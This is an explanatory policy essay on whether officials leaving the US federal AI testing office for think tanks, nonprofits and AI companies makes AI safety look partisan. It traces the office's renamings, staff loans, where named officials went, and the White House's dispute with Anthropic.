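# Does AI safety look partisan when departing officials join opposition-aligned organizations?

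## The federal AI safety office and the officials who left it

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small office in the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's administration has since renamed it twice. Its evaluators check, for example, whether a new model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Its founding director and other staff have left since the change of administration in January 2025.

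An AI company would probably hire an evaluator in that position. A university, a nonprofit that depends on grants from effective altruists, or a Washington think tank where several senior people served under Biden might hire her too. The think tank may offer the work closest to what she did in government, but it is also an opposition-aligned organization. That means observers associate it with the party out of power because of its staff, donors or positions, whether or not it accepts the description.

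The worry is that that job makes her old work look like a party project. Partisan coding happens when people come to see a subject, group or institution as belonging to one political party, whatever its members believe. If enough evaluators take such jobs, Republicans may conclude that AI testing is something Democrats do. That would hurt lasting restoration, meaning rebuilt government capacity that both parties accept and that survives the next change of power.

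The argument for joining an opposition-aligned organization is that it keeps a team together. If a dozen evaluators are still working on the same problems in one building, a friendly new administration can easily find them and rehire them soon after it takes office.

The think tank job could bring an evaluator back sooner and also give the next hostile administration a reason to remove her, because different people make the two decisions at different times. A friendly administration chooses whom to bring back in its first months, and a familiar team with known loyalties may suit it very well. Whether the rebuilt office lasts depends on the other party, whose officials will look at the staff list, perhaps four or eight years later, to judge which side the office is on.

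The job an official takes after leaving may also matter little. An office can become associated with a party before anyone leaves it, because of the president who founded it or the words in its name, and a departure then mostly confirms what people already thought. How far that happened with the federal AI safety office depends on its history.

### From safety institute to "super intelligence" center

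The Biden administration announced the institute on November 1, 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was meant to help carry out a large executive order on AI that Biden had signed two days earlier. The Commerce Department's press release named him in its title, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023). The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory more than 120 years old. The institute's first tasks ranged widely, from standards for testing the most advanced models to ways of authenticating AI-generated content, and Akin Gump also listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination.

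The institute could not compel a company to give it access to a model, so it needed agreements. It signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST announced on August 29, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks, and planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

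Trump revoked Biden's executive order soon after taking office in January 2025. The institute remained, but nobody outside the administration knew what would happen to it. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February after about a year. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation," Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported.

On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing probationary employees. These are new career civil servants in a trial period, typically a year, during which an agency can dismiss them far more easily than later on. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that the institute was so new that most of its staff were still in that period.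 On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the planned cut at NIST at 497 people and described the institute as gutted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice but that officials had not settled the final scope of the cuts.

The cut that followed was much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees at the start of March, and 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act's semiconductor program, according to Axios (2025). No technical staff were among those dismissed, so the evaluators who left later were not fired en masse in February 2025. They did spend some weeks expecting to be fired, though, and people who expect that start considering other jobs.

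Republican Senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran pushed back against gutting NIST, sources told Axios (2025). Young still hoped to pass a bipartisan bill to authorize the institute, under another name if necessary. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had killed that bill the year before, so the institute had no law of its own to protect it when Trump took office.

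In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball made a conservative case for keeping the office. Ball thought the Biden administration had made AI safety polarizing by stretching the term to cover everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction. Many people in Washington believed the institute was involved in making AI "woke," but Ball knew of nothing it had published that fit the description. According to Ball, its staff came mostly from the camp that worries about catastrophic risks, and any interest in bias and misinformation was the parent agency's. This is one observer's account, but if Ball is right, it is a clear case of partisan coding, in which people associated the office with a party because of its founder and its vocabulary, and the evaluators' actual work had little to do with it. This happened before most of the departures,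 so those departures cannot have caused it.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing in January, but in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," although the institute had no regulatory powers. He also promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

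The work changed less than the rhetoric. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also took on evaluating foreign AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Content authentication was not on the new list of tasks. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the same core mission with bipartisan support. Britain's center-left Labour government had also dropped the word "safety" that February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the body would no longer deal with bias or disinformation.

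In 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the office and then replaced him while he was still joining, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

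The Associated Press described the result on November 8 in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The office has yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) It has no permanent head, and the director of NIST fills in. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

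Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. If the account is accurate, the center now has a second reason to look partisan, this time as Republican, and a Democratic administration in 2029 could associate it with Trump.

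### Appointees, career staff and borrowed experts

The significance of a departure depends on the kind of official leaving. Political appointees are chosen by an administration and normally leave with it. Career officials are civil servants who are hired by an agency on merit and expected to serve presidents of either party. Ball's remark that virtually all of the institute's staff were on probation suggests that most were recently hired career officials.

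The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) also lets federal agencies borrow specialists from outside organizations for a limited time. People in AI policy often mention these assignments but seldom explain them.

State, local and tribal governments can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, as can accredited colleges and universities. The regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), also allows "other organizations" to lend staff. These are associations of state or local governments and their officials, federally funded research centers, and nonprofits that offer research, advice, education or similar services to governments or universities as one of their principal functions. A nonprofit has to apply to the borrowing agency with its articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status. Certification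 by one agency is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Ordinary companies are not on the list, so an AI developer cannot lend an engineer to the center this way, but a think tank may be able to.

The agency and the expert's home institution negotiate who pays. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that whoever benefits most should pay the larger share. The expert may come on "detail," in which case she remains an employee of her home institution for most purposes and usually stays on its payroll. Or the agency may give her a temporary federal appointment, which makes her a federal employee while it lasts. Because the agency may pay nothing, an outside organization, funded by its donors, can cover the salary of someone doing government work, which has political consequences.

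An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. After four continuous years, the expert must return to her home employer for at least twelve months before taking another assignment. She must have worked for that employer for at least 90 days before the assignment begins. Either institution can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if she is no longer employed by her home employer.

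Other rules keep these experts separate from the permanent staff. A borrowed expert can lead a project but cannot write a colleague's performance rating. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers her, including the ban on working on matters in which her home organization has a financial interest. The agreement should guarantee that she can return to her old job or a similar one. OPM tells agencies not to offer these experts permanent posts, because the program is not a route to a new career. Staff loans between federal offices are more flexible. MeriTalk reported that Conrad Stosz came to the institute on a temporary assignment from the White House budget office in April 2024 and had a permanent position as the institute's head of policy by August.

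The act also lets an agency lend a career official, but not a political appointee, to a university or an eligible nonprofit. She must then return to government service for at least as long as she was away. Such loans could in principle let a threatened team continue its work outside government, but the agency's management has to start the process, and a hostile administration has little reason to do so.

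Many of the AI safety nonprofits that lend experts or hire former officials receive money connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By its own count, it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and that the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself among the causes the money supports. Critics dispute how this money affects AI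 policy, but a former official can become associated with effective altruism just by taking a salary from one of these nonprofits.

### One job offer, three readings

Suppose the Democratic-leaning think tank makes its offer in the spring of 2025 to one official of each kind.

If Biden's team chose her as a political appointee, observers learn almost nothing from her joining a friendly institution afterward. Her party was public from the day she took office, and appointees normally make such moves after losing power. A later Democratic administration would expect to find her there, and Republicans would not have kept her on in any case.

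Observers learn more from the same move when a career evaluator makes it, because she was expected to run the same tests for any president. A Republican who knew nothing about her politics now has a hint, and may use it to judge the evaluations she signed and the colleagues who stayed. The hint may be a poor one. If she had just spent weeks waiting for a dismissal notice and the think tank was the first to call, she probably took the job more because she needed the income than because of her politics, but an observer in Congress sees only her new employer.

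The expert on loan may have been employed by the think tank all along. Her agreement provided for her return, so going back shows no new loyalty, and only a move to a third organization would be a new choice. People may suspect her much earlier, when she joins the government. A Senate Commerce Committee letter about Biden's executive order described staff who came through the IPA as "temporary—but influential" recruits from external organizations. Someone who sees the program that way will hold her think tank tie against her while she is still in office, and her departure will change little.

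When a former official joins a think tank, outsiders often cannot tell whether a neutral civil servant has picked a side or a borrowed expert has returned to their field. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists a leadership team that included Paul Christiano, who had founded a nonprofit AI research center, Mara Campbell, who came from another part of the Commerce Department, and Rob Reich, a professor on public service leave from Stanford. The release covers their careers in some detail but omits the terms on which the government hired them. Reich's leave implies a return to Stanford, but a reader who later saw one of the others on a think tank's website would have to guess which case applied.

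## Where the departing officials went

On March 1, 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, wrote on X that Biden's AI staffers had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over," according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). Some did, but "Biden AI staffers" could mean White House aides, Pentagon officials or the people who ran tests at the AI Safety Institute. There seems to be no full list of these staffers and where they work now, so anyone checking the claim has to rely on partial counts.

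### Two counts of former Biden officials

The larger count comes from *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group that follows people who move between government and business. By August 3, 2026, the group had found 98 senior Biden officials at companies and other organizations in the AI industry.

Its researchers searched the current staff and boards of AI companies for people who had served in Biden's executive branch. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, including model developers, chipmakers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms with prominent AI investments, and consultancies with AI clients.

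A week later the total had passed 100, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three. Anthropic's share was roughly one in seven, and more than half of the people on the list worked for none of the top three companies.

These figures can't show what share of Biden officials joined the industry, because the Project looked only for people who did and left out those who went to universities, law firms or state governments. Ninety-eight is small compared with the roughly 4,000 political posts a president fills, most of them fairly junior. It would be much larger compared with the number of senior officials who ever handled AI, but nobody knows how many there were.

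Most people on the list probably never worked on AI safety in government. The Project's newsletter names thirteen former officials at the four companies, and it describes none of them as coming from the AI Safety Institute. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, now at OpenAI, had senior jobs in the Commerce Department office that subsidizes chip factories. Katrina Mulligan, also at OpenAI, worked on special operations at the Pentagon, and Molly Montgomery, at Meta, worked on European affairs at the State Department. Joel Meyer, now at Anthropic, is one of those whose government work was closer to AI safety, since he set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force.

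Pirate Wires, a technology publication that considered Biden's approach to AI far too cautious, looked at a smaller group. It reviewed the current activities of 35 former Biden staffers whose work had involved AI policy, along with ten people from a Defense Department office whom it considered less partisan. It found that most of Biden's top AI alumni had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

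That is nearly the opposite of what Sacks described, and it is better evidence on this point, because the reviewers started with people who had worked on AI and then looked up their jobs. But it has its own bias, because Pirate Wires wrote mainly about the alumni it thought most likely to shape future policy. People who hope to write policy again have good reason to wait at a university or a think tank, so a list of them will contain a larger share of professors and fellows than a list of everyone who left.

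The same official can also be evidence for either side. Ben Buchanan coordinated AI policy in Biden's White House and is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He also advises Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Someone sorting officials by their main job would put him under universities, but Sacks could fairly cite him as an example of his point. The Revolving Door Project's stated method covers employees and board members, so an adviser might not appear on its list.

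### The testing center's own people

Neither count centers on the career staff who tested models. The best early evidence about them comes from Rob Reich, the Stanford professor who advised the institute. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a March talk to AI safety researchers, Reich (2025) said that "the vast majority" of the people who had worked there under Biden were still there. He said the few departures he knew of, including that of the director, Elizabeth Kelly, were all voluntary. Reich had left in January and qualified his account with "to the best of my knowledge," but it fits the earlier report that NIST dismissed no technical staff in its March cuts. More people have left since. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November 2026 mentions departures but gives no number.

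The Commerce Department named the institute's seven leaders in April 2024, long before anyone knew who would leave or where they would go. That list is a starting point for tracing where the leaders went.

Kelly fits Sacks' description best. She came from Biden's National Economic Council. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced her appointment, the council's head, Lael Brainard, said Kelly would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI." The Daily Beast reported that she joined Anthropic in March 2025, a month after leaving the institute. She is Head of Beneficial Deployments there, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

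Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had spent more than 25 years in the civil service. She started at NIST as a bench scientist in 1999 and was lead author of its guide to managing AI risks, according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*. She now directs the AI initiative at Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings (2025) announced her appointment on January 30, 2025, and noted that she had served under administrations of both parties. The mass firings at NIST probably had little to do with her move, since they were reported three weeks after the announcement and threatened recent hires.

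Two of the seven were on loan from universities. Reich told his audience that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything," since Stanford was lending him. He seriously considered staying, but he was using up his sabbatical, did not know what would happen to the institute, and had other projects to finish. He has returned to Stanford as a professor of political science, according to Stanford University's *Rob Reich*. Adam Russell returned to the University of Southern California and then went back into government, on loan to the National Science Foundation, where he leads the X-Labs initiative, according to ISI's *Adam Russell*.

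Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, stayed on after the change of administration. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI while remaining a senior technical adviser at the testing center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the company's board too, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer there. He has agreed to recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, although the department originally hired him to design and run them.

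The later jobs of the other two leaders, Mara Campbell and Mark Latonero, are harder to establish. Even so, at least two of the seven people who led Biden's AI Safety Institute were working for the federal government under Trump in 2026.

Public biographies also show where some people outside that first group went. Conrad Stosz was the institute's head of policy and later led the testing center. He is now head of governance at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for testing AI systems. Christina Knight, a senior policy adviser at the institute, had worked on AI policy for Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Her Stanford Law School biography, *Christina Q. Knight*, lists her as working on safety evaluations at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers.

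Jeremy Pelter, a federal official for nearly two decades who served as acting Commerce Secretary, made the closest thing to a move toward Republicans. In June 2026 he became chief operating officer of the Frontier Security Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The institute is a new Washington group whose parent, the Center for AI Safety, is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The institute's director, Isaac Harris, is a former Navy officer who worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The link to Republicans is weak because the committee, though created by a Republican majority, has members from both parties.

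| Person and government role | Kind of official | Where they went | Who funds it | Visible party tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly, institute director | Came from a political post in the White House | Anthropic | Investors, including Amazon and Google, and customers | Biden White House aide |
| Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer | Career official | Brookings | Donations and endowment | None of her own; many people see Brookings as center-left |
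| Rob Reich, senior adviser | On loan from Stanford | Back to Stanford | Tuition, gifts, endowment and grants | None clear |
| Adam Russell, chief vision officer | On loan from USC | Back to USC, then on loan to the National Science Foundation | University funds and research grants; Congress funds the foundation | None clear |
| Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Technical expert, hiring terms unclear | Stayed at the center; also OpenAI Foundation board | The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI | None clear; served under both administrations |
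| Conrad Stosz, head of policy, later led the center | Permanent staff, previously at the White House budget office | Transluce | Mostly philanthropy, with some earned revenue | None clear |
| Christina Knight, senior policy adviser | Hiring terms unclear | Scale AI | Investors, above all Meta, and customers | Worked for Biden's Commerce Secretary |
| Ben Buchanan, White House AI adviser | Borrowed academic, by his own account | Johns Hopkins; also advises Anthropic | University funds; Anthropic's investors and customers | Biden's special adviser on AI |
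| Jeremy Pelter, acting Commerce Secretary | Long-serving federal official | Frontier Security Institute | Philanthropy | None clear |

Buchanan was a special adviser to the president but not a political appointee. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, that he was one of the experts the government hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and that both Biden and Trump had used the law this way. He has also kept some contact with conservatives. He spoke at a 2025 symposium on AI and national security, according to *Ben Buchanan*, a page on the website of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network.

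None of the nine went to an organization that openly works for either party. One organization that does is the American Innovation Policy Forum, which aims to shape "the Democratic vision for AI ahead of 2028," according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Former senior Obama and Biden officials will sit on its advisory council. Its founder, Alex Roark, came from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms.

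The evidence does not support a mass move to one side, at least among the people whose paths are public. Sacks is right about Kelly and about several former National Security Council staff at Anthropic, such as Tarun Chhabra. But nine people with public biographies are a poor guide to where the evaluators who ran the tests went, since evaluators seldom have biographies on think tank websites. The table and the two counts could miss a dozen evaluators joining the same company.

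### Few employers to choose from

Testing frontier models requires access to them, preferably before release, and a lot of computing power. AI developers have both. Governments and a few outside testing groups can negotiate for access. Transluce complains in its fundraising appeal that labs privately conduct most analyses of the AI systems they deploy. An evaluator who wants to keep testing frontier models may therefore have to join a lab.

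The government had been the other big employer. The Biden White House's *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem* (June 2024) said that thousands of AI professionals had applied for federal jobs and that agencies were hiring hundreds of them, including through the U.S. Digital Service. On his first day back in office, Trump froze federal civilian hiring and turned the Digital Service into the home of Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. A month later, NIST staff faced the threat of firings, which Lawfare noted would also affect experts on the chips program. An evaluator leaving the institute that spring could not easily move to another agency and was looking for work at the same time as many other technical people from the government.

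Universities mainly took in people who already had positions there. Reich and Russell had jobs to return to because they were only on loan from their universities. A career official who had left industry to join NIST had no guaranteed job to go back to, and an evaluator without a doctorate or a publication record would struggle to get a faculty post.

The nonprofits depend heavily on philanthropy. Transluce wanted to raise $11 million in one year, slightly more than the testing center's annual budget. Customers supplied only about 20% of Transluce's funding. Much of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. While speaking at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, Reich asked whether his hosts had money from Open Philanthropy, guessed that they did, and told the audience that this was "a good bet" for organizations like theirs. Reich knows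 the grantmaker well because he sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that created it.

An official who joins a company instead may still be linked to the same donor. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner, he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

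The companies were hiring from the Trump administration too. Much of the demand was for people who understand Washington, and many of the officials the Revolving Door Project names took jobs in public policy, national security or government sales. According to the Project, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on in-house federal lobbying and $1.54 million on outside firms in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would spend about as much on lobbying in a year as the government spends on its testing center.

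The Project, which wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, is unsympathetic to the argument that they had no choice. It accepts that the administration may have pushed out some nonpolitical officials who had planned to stay, but points out that "the private sector is not just AI" and that well-qualified people can find jobs that don't involve AI or government relations. That is a fair answer to a former diplomat who now runs public policy at Meta, but it is much less persuasive for an evaluator, who would have to give up her specialty and whose skills would quickly become outdated.

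Some employers that might have made the choice easier for someone who expected to lose her job in February 2025 did not exist yet. The Frontier Security Institute, which has roots in the military and Congress, opened in June 2026, and the openly Democratic American Innovation Policy Forum opened that July.

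## How a job move is read as a sign of party

An evaluator with few possible employers may take a job for reasons unrelated to politics, but an observer who sees only the job will still infer party loyalty from it. Whether that inference is reasonable depends mostly on how many people without strong party loyalty would have made the same move.

### What one move can reveal

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much evidence should change a belief. Here the evidence is that an official joined an opposition-aligned organization, and the belief is that she is a partisan, meaning someone committed to one party. The numbers in this example are invented.

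An observer thinks that 40 of every 100 departing officials are partisans and 60 are neutral. The observer also thinks that 60% of the partisans would join an opposition-aligned employer, but only 20% of the neutrals. That makes 24 partisans and 12 neutrals who join, so a person who joins has a 24 in 36 chance of being a partisan, or 67%. As a formula:

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

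Now suppose the government has frozen hiring and universities have no posts, so half of the neutrals would take the opposition-aligned job because it is the only one available. Then 30 neutrals join along with the 24 partisans, and the estimate rises only from 40% to 44%.

| Out of 100 departing officials | Other jobs open | Other jobs closed |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans who join (of 40) | 24 | 24 |
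| Neutrals who join (of 60) | 12 | 30 |
| Chance that someone who joins is a partisan | 67% | 44% |

The example assumes that 60% of partisans go to the same employer in both cases. If the shortage of jobs raised that rate to 80%, the estimate would be 52%, still well below 67%.

An observer who treats joining an opposition-aligned organization as evidence that an official is a partisan should treat going elsewhere as evidence against it. When other jobs are open, 64 of the 100 officials go elsewhere, and 16 of those 64 are partisans. The estimated chance that an official who goes to a university or a state government is a partisan should therefore fall from 40% to 25%. In practice, people rarely write angry posts about officials who make these moves.

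The effect of a job move also depends on how likely people already thought it was that the official was a Democrat. That estimate would be close to 100% for one of Biden's political appointees, so a new job could hardly raise it, but it would be much lower for a career evaluator.

The share of neutral officials who would have made the same move is the hardest number for an outsider to get. A congressional aide who can't see which other jobs an evaluator applied for is in effect using the first column of the table, when the second may be closer to the truth.

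### Ten moves with one cause

Suppose all ten evaluators in a small office join the same opposition-aligned employer, and the observer wants to know whether the office had been hiring partisans. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the evaluators are either all partisan or all neutral, with the same 40% starting estimate and 60% and 20% chances of joining.

If the ten decisions were independent, each would triple the odds that the office was partisan, because partisans are three times as likely to join. The odds would rise from 2 to 3 at the start to about 39,000 to 1 after ten triplings, so the observer would be almost certain.

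There might also be a 10% chance that something sends the whole team to that employer regardless of the team's politics. For example, the government might threaten to close the office, and one lab might offer to hire everybody. A neutral office would then lose all ten people to that employer about 10% of the time, and a partisan office about 10.5% of the time, because even ten partisans rarely all choose the same employer independently. These rates are so close that seeing all ten move there raises the estimated chance that the office is partisan only from 40% to 41%.

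If the observer knew about only one evaluator's move, the estimate under the same assumptions would be 60%. So ten identical moves can be weaker evidence of partisanship than one, because ten people doing the same thing at once suggests a common cause. This result depends on the whole office moving together, and a few departures from a large staff would be harder to interpret. But the staff who left government in 2025 shared some reasons for leaving, including the hiring freeze and the threat of dismissal. Anthropic may also have hired several Biden officials because of a single decision to expand its Washington staff.

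Observers may not make this correction even when they know about the circumstances. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) asked people to judge the true opinion of someone who had written or spoken about a controversial topic, having either chosen the position or been assigned it. People took this difference into account, as they should, but according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, readers of an essay in favor of Fidel Castro still judged its writer to be relatively pro-Castro when they knew the writer had no choice. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large project that reran well-known psychology experiments, replicated a related finding from *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*. None of these studies was about careers, but an evaluator who says "it was the only offer I had" is asking people to make the same allowance for circumstances, which those readers did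 not fully make.

Memory could strengthen the impression of partisanship. In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann gave participants news about invented companies and attached the same story and image to identical pieces of news. A new item reminded participants of earlier ones like it, and they overreacted to the news. If that carries over to politics, a headline about another Biden official joining an AI company would remind readers of earlier headlines, and they would count the old hires again.

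People also label employers in a circular way. A company can come to look opposition-aligned because it hires Biden officials, and then the officials look partisan because they work there. Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic before its public fight with the White House, so someone who judges her choice by the company's reputation in 2026 is using information she did not have. Her move also contributed to that reputation.

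### The White House and Anthropic

Most voters have never looked up where a departing AI official went to work. Any opinion they have about the move probably came from a politician or commentator who had already read it as a sign of party.

The first signs came from unnamed sources in 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* cited one person's account of a White House meeting at which officials complained about Anthropic's lobbying and singled out its hiring of Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had served on Biden's National Security Council. Two sources told The Information that the hires had aggravated people working on AI in the administration. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks had taken the hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that Anthropic would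 not go along with his agenda.

In these reports the officials were evidence about the company. Nobody in them claimed that Kelly's model tests had been biased.

Sacks made his best-known attacks that October, and the published quotations from them don't mention hiring. On October 14 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it was scaring people into accepting rules that would suit it. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy." He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where AI was heading. When Lee's column suggested that the White House was targeting Anthropic for its principles, Sacks replied that the company had positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration,"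 according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks' posts and joined in the criticism, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on October 21 that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). "We've hired Republicans and Democrats alike," he wrote, pointing to an advisory council that included senior former Trump officials. He said Anthropic chose people for their expertise, integrity and competence.

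This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Anthropic hires only Democrats, but he gave no numbers, and hiring for the most visible jobs supported the charge. In June 2025, according to The Information, Anthropic had been close to hiring a Republican as its head of government relations. It called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. White House officials would deal with the head of government relations far more often than with a member of an advisory council.

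Observers disagreed about who counted as a Republican. Semafor named Benjamin Merkel, a legislative analyst, as one of Anthropic's policy staff who had worked for Republicans. The Daily Beast listed him among the Biden people because he had been a special assistant to Biden and his liaison to the Senate until January 2025. He could have worked for both parties. The Daily Beast, which is hostile to Trump, presented the hires as part of the "Trump resistance," so the partisan reading did not come only from Republicans.

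Sacks made the hiring argument himself on March 1, 2026, in his post about Biden's AI staffers going to Anthropic. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group. He was responding to a 2024 interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden officials had planned to limit AI to two or three big companies under government control. Sacks therefore linked a complaint about what the officials had done in government to their next employer.

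Dan Schneider, a vice president at the group's parent organization, went further and said he now understood why the Biden administration had given grants for algorithms that he believed were meant to eliminate right-leaning media. This is spillover, the spread of a judgment about some experts to their colleagues or former institution. Schneider also extended the judgment to the past, using the 2025 jobs to explain grants that other people had made earlier. He offered no evidence that the staffers who joined Anthropic had anything to do with those grants.

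During the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, a Pentagon official extended the inference from the company's staff to the models themselves. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, worried that a model might have a policy bias that came from "their constitution, their culture, their people." (The constitution is Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.) The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* quoted the remark and also listed the Biden alumni on Anthropic's staff. Michael did not mention the alumni in the quotation, and "their people" could mean anyone at the company.

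### Why OpenAI drew less of this criticism

The Revolving Door Project found more Biden officials at OpenAI than at Anthropic, yet Sacks' March post named only Anthropic. This suggests that hiring Biden officials was not enough to anger the White House.

The comparison is imperfect because the Project made its count well after the complaints began and included many people whose government work had little to do with AI. Anthropic's recruits also included some of the best-known people in Biden's AI policy, and a Trump official undoing that policy would notice them first. Even so, the difference in treatment is large enough to suggest that observers were reacting to something besides the hires.

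Policy is the most obvious possible reason for the conflict between Anthropic and the White House. Anthropic opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Trump's allies wanted in his 2025 budget bill, then supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Semafor reported that one of Anthropic's advisers also criticized a deal to send American AI technology to Gulf states. The company would not let agencies use its models for domestic surveillance, and according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, it turned down requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, thought the United States was in a race with China and that regulation would slow it down.

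The dispute over state regulation explains the October posts better than hiring does, since Sacks named it as his grievance. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also read the feud as an argument about AI safety. But a policy disagreement is not necessarily partisan. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, so nearly every Republican senator ended up on Anthropic's side. The White House could have treated the company as a critic with some Republican allies, but the Biden hires made it easier to treat it as a Democratic critic.

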